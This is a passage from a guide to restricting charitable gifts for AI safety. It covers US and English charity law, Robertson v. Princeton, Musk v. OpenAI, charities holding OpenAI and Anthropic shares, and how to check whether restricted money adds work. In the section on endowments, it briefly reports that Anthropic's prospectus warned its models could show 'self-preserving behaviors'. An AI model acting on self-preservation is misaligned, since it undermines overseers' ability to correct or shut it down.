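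English trustees have similar duties. *The Essential Trustee*, the main guidance from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, tells trustees to carry out the charity's purposes, act in its best interests, manage its resources responsibly and use reasonable care and skill. Charities that follow the sector's accounting rules report restricted and unrestricted funds separately. Trustees who misspend a restricted fund may have to repay it personally, though a court or the Commission can excuse those who acted honestly and reasonably. American directors are usually not personally liable unless they acted in bad faith, served their own interests or were grossly careless.

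### Changing the purpose

The easiest way to change a restriction under UPMIFA is to ask the donor. Colorado Code's *Release or Modification of Restrictions on Management, Investment, or Purpose* (2022) lets a charity lift or alter a restriction if the donor consents in a record, as long as the new use is one of the charity's charitable purposes. Under the official comment, the donor can't use this power of consent to move the money to another charity.

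If the donor refuses or has died, the charity can apply to a court, and must notify the state attorney general. The court can use cy pres, the power to redirect a gift to a similar purpose, only if the original purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The model law added "wasteful" to the traditional list, and a laboratory with an outdated method would have to rely on that ground. Nonprofit Issues' *May donor change restrictions on charitable gift?* suggests that this would be difficult, using the example of a gift to a football team. A court would be unlikely to call that gift wasteful just because the team keeps losing.

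The laboratory has a better argument than the football team, since the gift was meant to produce useful knowledge and each dollar now buys a fifth as much of it. But the research method still works, and a lawsuit could use up much of the remaining $500,000. A related doctrine, equitable deviation, lets a court change the means while keeping the purpose. Its test is looser and includes circumstances the donor didn't foresee. Under UPMIFA, however, the doctrine applies to how a charity manages or invests a fund, and a judge might not see the choice of a research method as management.

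A charity can also redirect a small, old fund without going to court, 60 days after notifying the attorney general. The model law's suggested limit is $25,000, which the Michigan Legislature kept. California's statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets the limit at $100,000 and also requires notice to the donor. Colorado's limit also started at $100,000 and is adjusted for inflation, while Indiana's is $250,000, according to Counsel Stack. In all these states the fund must be more than 20 years old. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme in 2016, so its first restricted grants couldn't qualify until 2036, and charities will have spent nearly all of that money by then.

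People who work with donors and charities disagree about whether UPMIFA gives the right weight to donors' intent and charities' need for flexibility. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent*, a 50-state review by a group that promotes donors' interests, argues that many states protect donors too weakly. UPMIFA's drafters did choose not to require charities to tell donors when they ask a court to change a restriction, and relied on judges and attorneys general to protect donors' intent. On the other hand, the cy pres standard is hard to meet, which is a problem in a field where a method can become outdated within a year. A fallback clause avoids most of the problem for both sides, because the donor decides in advance how far the charity can depart from the original purpose.

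English law makes it easier for the laboratory to change the gift's purpose. Under the Charities Act 2011, the court or the Charity Commission can redirect a gift when its original purpose is no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the money, considering the spirit of the gift and current social and economic conditions. Trustees have a duty to seek a change when one is needed. A laboratory in London could argue that paying for a superseded method fails this test, and the Commission can approve a new purpose without a trial.

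The Charities Act 2022 made it easier for charities to deal with appeals that raise too little or too much. Say a charity appeals for £200,000 to audit a model and raises only £30,000. If a donor gave £120 or less in the year, the charity can use the money for another purpose without offering a refund, unless the donor asked in writing for it back if the appeal failed. It generally has to offer a refund to donors who gave more. The trustees can redirect up to £1,000 by their own resolution, and need the Commission's consent for more. The charity could avoid most of this by saying in the appeal what will happen to the money if the audit can't go ahead.

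### Donor-advised funds and private foundations

The money in a donor-advised fund belongs to the fund's sponsor, a charity such as Fidelity Charitable. US law doesn't require the sponsor to follow the donor's advice, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), but sponsors nearly always do because they compete for donors.

Because the sponsor makes the grant, the restriction belongs in the sponsor's grant letter. If the letter reads "general support" and the donor writes "for interpretability" in a private email, the recipient could reasonably follow the letter. A recipient that wants a restriction lifted should get consent from both the sponsor and the donor, since it isn't obvious which of them counts as the donor under UPMIFA. English law has no special statute for these funds, but the result is similar, because the sponsoring charity's trustees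 own the money and must make the final decision.

US federal law bars donor-advised funds from making grants to individuals, so an adviser who wants to support an independent AI safety researcher has to go through a charity. If a grant gives the donor or adviser more than an incidental benefit, that person can owe a tax of 125% of the benefit.

A private foundation is a charity that typically gets its money from one person, family or company. The tax rules are stricter for these foundations because the founder can control them. The rules on self-dealing prohibit most transactions between the foundation and its "disqualified persons", who include large donors, managers and their families. The founder can't sell shares to the foundation or borrow from it, even on terms that favour the foundation. The tax on a prohibited deal is 10% of the amount involved for each year, and rises to 200% if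 the parties don't undo the deal.

The same rules mostly don't cover the conflict that worries people in AI safety. A company becomes a disqualified person through ownership only if people who are already disqualified hold more than 35% of its votes. Anthropic's seven founders together held about 10% of its stock, according to figures from its flotation. Unless their votes far exceed that share, or the company has given large sums to the foundation, a founder's foundation could pay an outside group to test Claude without legally engaging in self-dealing. A favourable report might raise the founder's wealth, but tax law would probably treat this as an incidental benefit. A charity that wants protection from this conflict therefore has to write its own rules.

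Foundations also have to supervise some grants closely. They can give to an American public charity without special procedures. For a grant to a company or to most other organisations, the foundation must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement that limits the money to charitable purposes, collect regular reports and report the grant to the tax authorities. Lawyers call this expenditure responsibility, and a foundation that skips it owes a tax of 20% of the grant. A foundation that funds a safety start-up must therefore restrict the grant in writing. For research grants to individuals, the Internal Revenue Service must generally approve the foundation's selection procedure in advance.

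### Who can enforce a restriction

State attorneys general are the main enforcers in the US, protecting donors' intent and the public's interest in charitable money. They have limited staff for this and tend to take up large or scandalous cases, so a donor with a complaint about a $200,000 grant may get no help. Whether the donor can sue instead depends on the state. In 2022 a Colorado appeals court refused to hear a donor's case against the University of Colorado Foundation, although the donor had transferred the gift "in trust". California's courts have been more willing to hear such cases.

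In England, the Attorney General and the Charity Commission are primarily responsible for enforcing a charity's legal duties. Other people can sue only if they have a sufficient interest in the charity, and they normally need the Commission's permission. A past donation doesn't automatically give the donor a sufficient interest.

### Robertson v. Princeton

In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million for the graduate programme of Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School, which trained people for public service. The money went into a separate foundation with seven board members, four from the university and three from the family. Her son William and other relatives sued in July 2002. According to Ollwerther's *Robertson lawsuit settled*, they objected to Princeton hiring its own investment company to manage the endowment, and to $22 million in building spending,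 which they said the board hadn't authorised. They also claimed that Princeton had neglected the goal of preparing students for the federal government, and they wanted to move the whole foundation elsewhere.

The parties settled in December 2008, about six weeks before the scheduled trial. Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008) sets out the terms. The foundation dissolved, and its assets, worth more than $900 million that June, went into a restricted fund that Princeton alone controls. The foundation's money also repaid $40 million of the family's legal costs and provided $50 million, plus interest, for a new family foundation to prepare students for government service.

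Each side had spent over $40 million on the case, so together they spent more than twice the original gift, without adjusting for inflation. Much of this came out of the gift. The foundation was to pay the family's $40 million and, according to Ollwerther, about $25 million of Princeton's costs. The family had paid its lawyers from another of its charities, the Banbury Fund, whose assets fell, by Princeton's account, from about $50 million to under $10 million.

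Both sides claimed success, and because they settled, no court ruled on whether Princeton had broken the terms. William Robertson called the result "more than a slap on the wrist", while Princeton's general counsel said the family had never offered to settle for less than seven times as much.

The family could fight for so long partly because three of the plaintiffs sat on the foundation's board, which gave them a role in its affairs that ordinary donors lack. The case also shows that a binding purpose isn't enough if it is vague. Both sides agreed that the money was for training public servants, but not on how much of the programme had to lead to federal jobs. A donor who funds a fellowship for AI safety careers could have the same argument about graduates who join AI developers, so the agreement should say whether those jobs count. Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, said the arrangement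 worked while Marie's husband Charles was alive to explain what he wanted, and broke down when his son began to reinterpret it. Clause 6 of the sample names a successor for this reason.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave the nonprofit OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. By then OpenAI had moved its staff and nearly all the intellectual property it had developed as a nonprofit into a for-profit subsidiary.

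In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's planned restructuring before trial, because it was unclear whether a trust existed. She added that if one did, the balance of equities would "certainly tip" towards Musk, Fortune (2025) reported. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted in the same article, doubted that Musk had a case, arguing that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from converting.

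OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing among other things that Musk hadn't made the donations at all. He had paid first through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI. The judge refused in January 2026. She reasoned in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. Unlike the donor in *Pinkert*, who had sued his fund over its fees, Musk was suing the recipient over the terms of the gift. She also held that California law lets the donor who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. If donors lost that right by using an intermediary, she wrote, many charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce.

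It was less clear whether Musk's donations had created a trust. A gift can create one if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk had simply supported its mission. The judge replied that a purpose can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does, as when someone gives a research hospital money for medical research. She left open until trial whether Musk had attached his two conditions.

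His evidence on that point shows why a written agreement matters. He relied on his own testimony and the founders' emails about openness and public benefit. In one of the clearest, from September 2017, he refused to fund OpenAI further without a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that he had already given most of the money when he received assurances in reply. A one-page agreement in 2016 could have settled whether the conditions existed, though the parties might still have argued about what "open source" required.

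The three-week trial didn't resolve the question. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form and didn't reach the underlying dispute, and the judge adopted their finding. The cut-off for the first claim was August 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and announced it publicly in March 2019. Musk said he didn't understand the full extent of the change until 2023.

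Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. The next day he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims, which would have let him appeal before the rest of the case was over. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary written some time after 10 August 2026, she hadn't granted the request and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI has filed an appeal against OpenAI, but it concerns trade secrets. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that the judge appointed a mediator in July, when Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending.

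A donor in California can cite the January order when suing over a gift made through a donor-advised fund. But other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's ruling, and a court in Colorado might well refuse to hear the same donor's case. Public officials had more influence on OpenAI's structure than Musk did. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and let it go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI made commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control.

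The verdict also makes annual reports more important to donors, because a report that shows money going to the wrong purpose will probably start the limitation period even if the donor never reads it. Under clause 4 of the sample, a donor in Musk's position would have received a statement every March, and a lawyer could have told him by 2019 that he had about three years to sue.

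## Running a charitable fund that holds an AI company's shares

In October 2025, California and Delaware allowed a restructuring that left a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of OpenAI and control of its board. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5% of Anthropic's shares. Each holding is worth far more than all philanthropic funding for AI safety to date, so it matters who decides how to use it and who could stop a bad decision.

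The table compares the two with other ways of holding AI shares for charity.

| Holder of the shares | Who picks the decision-makers | What binds them | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its existing directors | Charity law and the October 2025 terms | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | The fund's own agreement and Anthropic's promises | Mostly Anthropic |
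| Founder who has pledged shares | The founder decides alone | Nothing, until the founder gives | Nobody |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity | Charity law and tax rules | Attorneys general and tax authorities |
| Private foundation | Usually the donor or the donor's family | Charity law and stricter tax rules | Attorneys general and tax authorities |

### The OpenAI Foundation

The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT, because it holds special governance rights, not because of its 26% stake. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

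When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, every director of the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, also sat on the board of the company, OpenAI Group, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. If the directors who sat on both boards had then recused themselves from a decision about a grant to a group that tests ChatGPT, Kolter would have decided alone.

The terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general deal with some of this. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns. A Foundation committee, which Kolter chairs, can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but can't join the board. OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. The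 Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, had no seat on the company's board.

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, that Paul Christiano had joined its board. If he stays off the company's board, he and Kolter meet the requirement. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the organisation from which METR split off, so he might have to recuse himself from decisions about a grant to METR.

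The terms provide strong oversight of safety decisions inside OpenAI, because they give a Foundation committee a veto and state officials a reason to monitor those decisions. They do much less to limit conflicts of interest in grantmaking. Company directors must ignore investors' returns when they release a model, but that rule doesn't stop Foundation directors from considering the value of their endowment when they choose whom to fund.

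### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company it wholly owns, and that the plan needed stockholders' approval. Reports since the flotation differ on whether the fund has received the shares. UA.News says it has, while the Associated Press report on KSL still describes the transfer of the 5% stake as a plan.

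The LLC form leaves nearly all the power with Anthropic. The law professor Steven Dean points out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund doesn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. The fund's stake of nearly 850 million shares was worth about $70 billion at the offer price, so under the same rule it would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year.

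A charity that had counted on a grant from Anthropic could do little if the company decided not to make it. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders in a listed public benefit corporation need shares worth $2 million, or 2% of the company if that is less, to sue over how the board balances profit against the public benefit. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which many investors could afford. But such a suit would cover the board's balancing in general, and a promise to make grants might be only a small part of that.

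Anthropic chose an LLC for flexibility. The fund could make large gifts to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who have lost their jobs to AI. A US charity can also help such people, but it has to show that they need the help.

The fund will hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which carry no vote until the fund sells them, according to thezvi's close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The fund therefore can't use its stake to press Anthropic on safety, as the OpenAI Foundation can with OpenAI. The lack of votes also answers an earlier objection from Vijar Kohli, a software investor, that whoever ran the fund would gain votes over Anthropic, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported. In October, before the prospectus came out, Anthropic said it would publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

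It is less clear who will run the fund. By default an LLC's owner makes its decisions, which here means Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are independent of Anthropic's managers and investors, chooses the directors for a majority of the board's seats. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the trust as separate from the fund, so the trustees would influence grants only through the directors they elect. One trustee resigned in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which shows how close the trust and the company are, though it doesn't prove that he lacked independence as a trustee.

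Anthropic's founders direct 50.1% of the votes on many corporate matters through an entity called Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%, and UA.News gives the first threshold as $124.50 a share. If the board then added the full 2%, the fund would have about 1.19 billion shares worth $148 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price would more than double the fund's value. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* reports that Anthropic compares these additions to executive pay awards. Companies make such awards so that executives will care about the share price, and the additions could have the same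 effect on the fund's managers.

Anthropic says that none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political contributions in any country. US law already bars charities from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying, and some donors avoid using a charity for that reason. The law firm Withers' article *Patagonia 2.0* describes how founders learned from the gift of the clothing company Patagonia that they could devote a business to a cause and still pay for political work. Anthropic has given up this freedom for the fund, but only through a promise, and the promise doesn't cover the company's other money, so the company was able to give $20 million to Public First Action.

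The fund may never support outside AI safety work. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic plans to keep much of its public benefit work, including AI safety, inside the company.

### The founders' pledges and the staff match

The report on KSL valued the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion, based on the offer price. The promise is voluntary and revocable, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business article in Dagens PS. A founder who changed their mind would face bad publicity but probably not a lawsuit, since a charity usually can't enforce a promise it hasn't relied on.

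The founders also wouldn't lose control of Anthropic by keeping the promise. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that, according to the prospectus, Founder LLC's votes don't depend on how much stock its members own. This is useful if you trust the founders to run Anthropic safely and worry about who would replace them. But a founder who gives most of their shares to a foundation would still run the company that the foundation's grantees might investigate.

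About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the staff match, which is three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer ones. According to UA.News, the prospectus sets aside more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026. These shares would be worth about $46 billion at the offer price. TechCrunch estimates that employees themselves have pledged about $23 billion, UA.News reports. The total depends on the share price on the day of each gift and on whether employees fulfil their pledges.

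Anthropic employees who pledge shares to charity get voting power as well as a charitable match. According to thezvi, the company's Class E stock carries votes on special matters but no claim on profits, and employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. Staff who pledge the most therefore have the most say when founders and employees seek to overrule the trust. Other shareholders bear some of the cost of the match, because each new share reduces their percentage of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

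Anthropic says that these commitments and the fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares, but the published numbers add up to around 18%: 5% in the fund, about 8% pledged by the founders, a little over 3% from the company's match, and between 1% and 2% from employees' own gifts. Only the fund's 5% goes into an LLC, and individuals control most of the rest until they give it away. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrongly complained that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity in an LLC.

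### When the endowment is the overseen company

Rules on conflicts of interest usually cover personal stakes, such as a director's own shares. A charity that depends on an AI company's stock has a conflict even if nobody on its board owns any. An OpenAI Foundation director who had no OpenAI shares and had never worked there would still know that a damaging report on OpenAI would leave the Foundation with less to give away. Recusal doesn't solve this, because every other director is in the same position.

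If a critical finding cut the value of the Foundation's $130 billion stake by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion, or 13 times the $1 billion it plans to give away in 2026. If a $2 million grant to an evaluator had a 1% chance of producing such a finding, the expected loss would be $130 million, or 65 times the grant.

A loyal director shouldn't turn the grant down for that reason. The Foundation's mission is for advanced AI to benefit all of humanity, and the endowment is only a means to that end. A flaw serious enough to wipe out a tenth of OpenAI's value might do more harm than $13 billion of grants could repair, and some of the loss would come anyway if somebody else found the flaw. Directors may still give the endowment too much weight, because they can see it fall in their accounts but can only guess at the harm a finding prevented.

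It is also not clear that safety findings often move valuations by 10%. Anthropic warned in its own prospectus that its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", as Sultan and Shah noted, and investors still valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The calculation shows how strong the incentive could be if a finding did lower the share price, but it doesn't predict that one will.

Selling shares would weaken the fund's incentive to favour the company, and charity law usually favours selling when an endowment depends on one company. Under the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a charity must diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, the fund would serve its purposes better without diversification. The charity must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep donated property.

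The OpenAI Foundation could argue that this duty doesn't apply to its stake. UPMIFA exempts assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose, and the Foundation can say that it holds OpenAI's stock to keep OpenAI to its mission. That argument is good for its governance rights but weaker for its 26% stake, because the Foundation could sell some of its shares and still appoint the board. Anthropic's fund has more freedom because it isn't organised only for charity, so UPMIFA probably doesn't cover it.

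In addition, a private foundation and its insiders, such as large donors, generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them. Withers describes a narrow exception for a foundation that owns a whole business, as with Paul Newman's food company, but an AI developer with outside investors wouldn't qualify. A foundation may also hold up to 2% of a company regardless of how much its insiders own. The Anthropic stake linked to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna is at most 0.8%, well below that limit. The 20% limit doesn't apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one.

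English trustees must also consider diversification, and they may have a second reason to sell. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the High Court held that trustees can exclude investments they reasonably believe conflict with the charity's purposes, after weighing the likely financial cost. An AI safety charity could rely on this ruling to sell donated shares in a developer it considered reckless.

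The Packard Foundation in California lost heavily because it held mostly shares in Hewlett-Packard and a company split off from it. When technology stocks crashed, its assets fell from about $13 billion in 1999 to under $5 billion in 2002, and it cut its grants by more than half. But officials don't always want a charity to diversify. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it, partly to diversify its holdings. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, which threatened local jobs, and the trust dropped the plan.

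A charity can get much of the benefit by building a reserve. If the OpenAI Foundation sold $10 billion of shares, about 8% of its stake at the October 2025 value, it could pay for ten years of grants at the 2026 rate whatever happened to OpenAI. It would still gain from OpenAI's success, but a bad report could no longer threaten next year's budget. The sale would be harder than selling listed shares, because OpenAI isn't publicly traded and the Foundation would have to find buyers.

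### Does outside scrutiny depend on AI valuations?

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If that is right, the money for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices, even when it comes from a separate funder. The article's main example is Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack and is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

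Redwood is a weak example. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, and they were funding AI safety years before anyone could sell Anthropic shares on a stock exchange. Redwood's $36 million is less than 0.4% of the $10.1 billion in Good Ventures' latest tax filing. Good Ventures could very likely still fund Redwood if Anthropic's shares became worthless, though some of the $10.1 billion may be Anthropic stock.

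A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. The transfer may also have tied their giving more closely to Anthropic's share price. Before it, the couple might have absorbed a fall in the price from their private wealth without changing their giving, whereas now the whole loss would fall on a charity.

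The argument is much more convincing about growth. Coefficient expects its AI safety commitments in 2026 to be about six times those of 2024, which would be about a tenth of Good Ventures' reported assets. Good Ventures also pays for global health and other causes, so it can't spend at this rate for long unless its assets grow or new donors arrive. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said it wants to spend faster because of the AI wealth he expects. In July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator and grantmaker, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work later. If AI valuations collapsed, existing grants would probably continue, but with fewer renewals and less money for new groups.

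How much of the field's funding is exposed depends on what you count. The six large funders listed earlier expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. About 14% of that is from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly shares in one AI developer. The proportion rises to about 74% if you also count Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both invested in Anthropic. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a crash would remove, because the lower one leaves out a lot of money that AI wealth made possible, and the higher one includes grants even if the donor could easily pay for them from other assets.

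The value of an AI company's shares can fall quickly. In their first week of trading, Anthropic's shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November to $82.78 on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. A 5% stake in the company lost about $24 billion on paper in those five days. The newspaper attributed the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and worries about the cost of data centres, and mentioned no safety finding. Ordinary market swings may threaten the budget of a charity that holds these shares more than any evaluator's findings would.

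Some of this dependence could be useful, because AI companies that are worth more can train larger models, which leaves more to check, and funding that grows with the companies has a better chance of keeping up. But a crash doesn't make existing models safer, and a company that is short of money may cut its own safety staff first. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI safety groups lost a major donor just as public use of AI began to grow quickly.

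### The case for keeping the shares

A charity that holds an AI company's shares can spend far more than any private donor in AI safety has. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, nearly twice what funders spent on AI safety in 2025 by the highest count. That $1 billion is less than 1% of the value of the Foundation's stake. If Anthropic's fund paid out 5% a year, it could give away $3.5 billion, about twice what the six large AI safety funders expect to spend in 2026. A government could spend as much but would have to persuade taxpayers.

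Selling early to avoid a conflict can also be expensive. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake for $884 million in 2024. At the flotation, that stake would have been worth tens of billions of dollars, even after dilution from new shares. A safety charity that had sold the same stake to stay independent would have given up more money than the whole field has ever received. But nobody knew that in 2024, and the shares the Packard Foundation held had also soared before they crashed.

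Another reason for a fund to keep its ties to the company is control. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of a dangerous model, rather than just publish a report on it as an outside charity might. If you think the biggest risks come from what developers do in the next few years, that power may do more to reduce them than independent grants would. This is a good reason to keep the governance rights, but a weaker reason to keep every share.

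The size of these funds only helps if the money is spent, and so far little of it has to be. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it is exempt from the payout rule for private foundations, which would require it to give away about $6.5 billion a year based on the October 2025 value of its stake. Anthropic's LLC and founders with revocable pledges have no such duty either.

Turning the shares into grants could also take many years. A fund like Anthropic's can raise cash by selling shares or collecting dividends, if the company ever pays them, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter explains in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Anthropic says roughly 20% of the company is dedicated to the public good. That is about 3.4 billion shares, three times as many as investors bought in the largest IPO in history. Selling them all quickly would push down the price,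 so the charities have good reason to sell slowly and will still own a lot of Anthropic while the groups they fund are studying it.

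## Checking whether restricted money reaches the stated cause

Clause 4 of the sample agreement requires a laboratory to report each year what it spent on salaries, computing and overhead. The report would reveal spending on the wrong purpose, but not whether the laboratory did more work on the right purpose than it would have without the gift. A recipient can follow the terms exactly and still do little for the donor's cause. The table lists four ways this can happen and the direction of each effect.

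| What happens | Example | Effect on the named cause |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient moves its own money elsewhere (fungibility) | A gift for interpretability pays salaries that general support used to cover | Less extra work than the gift's size suggests, and sometimes none |
| The funder widens the definition of safety | "AI safety" grows to include pandemic preparedness | Negative if the donor meant the narrower cause, otherwise neutral |
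| The work mainly improves products | A grant makes a chatbot more reliable | A small gain, or a loss if the work mostly speeds up AI development |
| Applicants reshape their plans to fit a call | A theorist applies to study jailbreaks | Positive if the funder's topic is the better one, negative if it is worse |

### Fungibility and additionality

What matters to the donor is additionality, or the extra work on the named purpose. In dollars:

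additionality = gift − the recipient's own money withdrawn from that purpose

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $0.8 million of its general support on interpretability next year. A donor then gives it $1 million for interpretability, and the laboratory moves $0.6 million of its own money to policy work. It now spends $1.2 million on interpretability instead of $0.8 million, so the gift added $0.4 million. The accounts will correctly show that the whole $1 million was spent on interpretability, but in effect the donor paid for $0.4 million of extra interpretability work and $0.6 million of policy work.

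A recipient can't withdraw more of its own money than it had planned to spend. If the laboratory had planned to put only $0.1 million of its own into interpretability, at least $0.9 million of the gift would be extra. A donor who worries about fungibility should therefore look for work the recipient couldn't otherwise afford. A modest gift towards something the recipient already does well may feel safest to give, but it is the most likely to add nothing.

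Other funders react too. If a second donor sees the $1 million and cancels a $0.3 million grant to the same team, the extra money falls to $0.1 million. But a gift can also add more than its own value, as when a dollar from a new donor lets Good Ventures give another dollar to a group that wants several funders.

Fungibility doesn't always harm the donor. The laboratory may have moved the $0.6 million because its policy team needed it more, and a donor who trusts the laboratory's judgement has no reason to object. General support would have suited that donor just as well, with less paperwork. But the move does harm a donor who thinks the policy work is useless, because their gift has paid for most of a year of it.

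Some donors claim that their money will pay for additional work, in terms an outsider could test. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the UK-led research fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported OpenAI's statement that the money would not influence how the fund chose projects and would let it support more of those it had already vetted. The gift brought the fund to more than £27 million ($34 million at the article's exchange rate), so OpenAI supplied about 22%. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, so the gift should pay for about six of the largest or 120 of the smallest. To confirm that it paid for additional projects, someone would have to compare the number of grants with the fund's plans before the gift and check that neither the British government nor any other backer had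 cut its contribution.

### The ARM Fund

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is unusually open about fungibility. It grants all of each donation except payment fees, raises its overhead separately, and receives the money through two charities that must spend it on the fund's purpose. But it tells donors that some of its applicants will probably also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, so a gift is likely to free money at that fund, which also supports other work, such as biosecurity.

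Here the money that moves belongs to another funder, not to the recipient, but the calculation is similar. Say a donor gives the ARM Fund $100,000, which pays for a safety researcher's project. Without the gift, there was a 50% chance that the Long-Term Future Fund would have paid for the same project. If the Long-Term Future Fund spends 70% of the freed money on AI safety, then on average $15,000 goes to other causes and AI safety gains $85,000.

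Those percentages are invented, but even in their worst case, where the Long-Term Future Fund would certainly have paid for the project, 70% of the gift would still add to AI safety. Caleb Parikh, who works on both funds, has made most of his Long-Term Future Fund grants in AI safety. That suggests the real share is above half, although he is only one of the people choosing grants, and the freed money might not be spent in the usual way.

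A donor who worries about catastrophes of any kind may not mind the overlap. It matters more to someone who chose the ARM Fund because they think biosecurity already has enough money. That donor could ask how many of the ARM Fund's recent grantees also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and what the two funds do when both want to support the same project.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants by category

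A funder that defines its cause more broadly than readers assume is harder to spot than one that moves money to another cause, because it can still spend everything as it said it would. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest example.

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants. Observer reported that these included $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", or keeping AI much smarter than people under control. Those two grants make up 26% of the total. The share for safety may be higher, since the nonprofit's tax return for that year mentions support for several charities working on AI research and safety.

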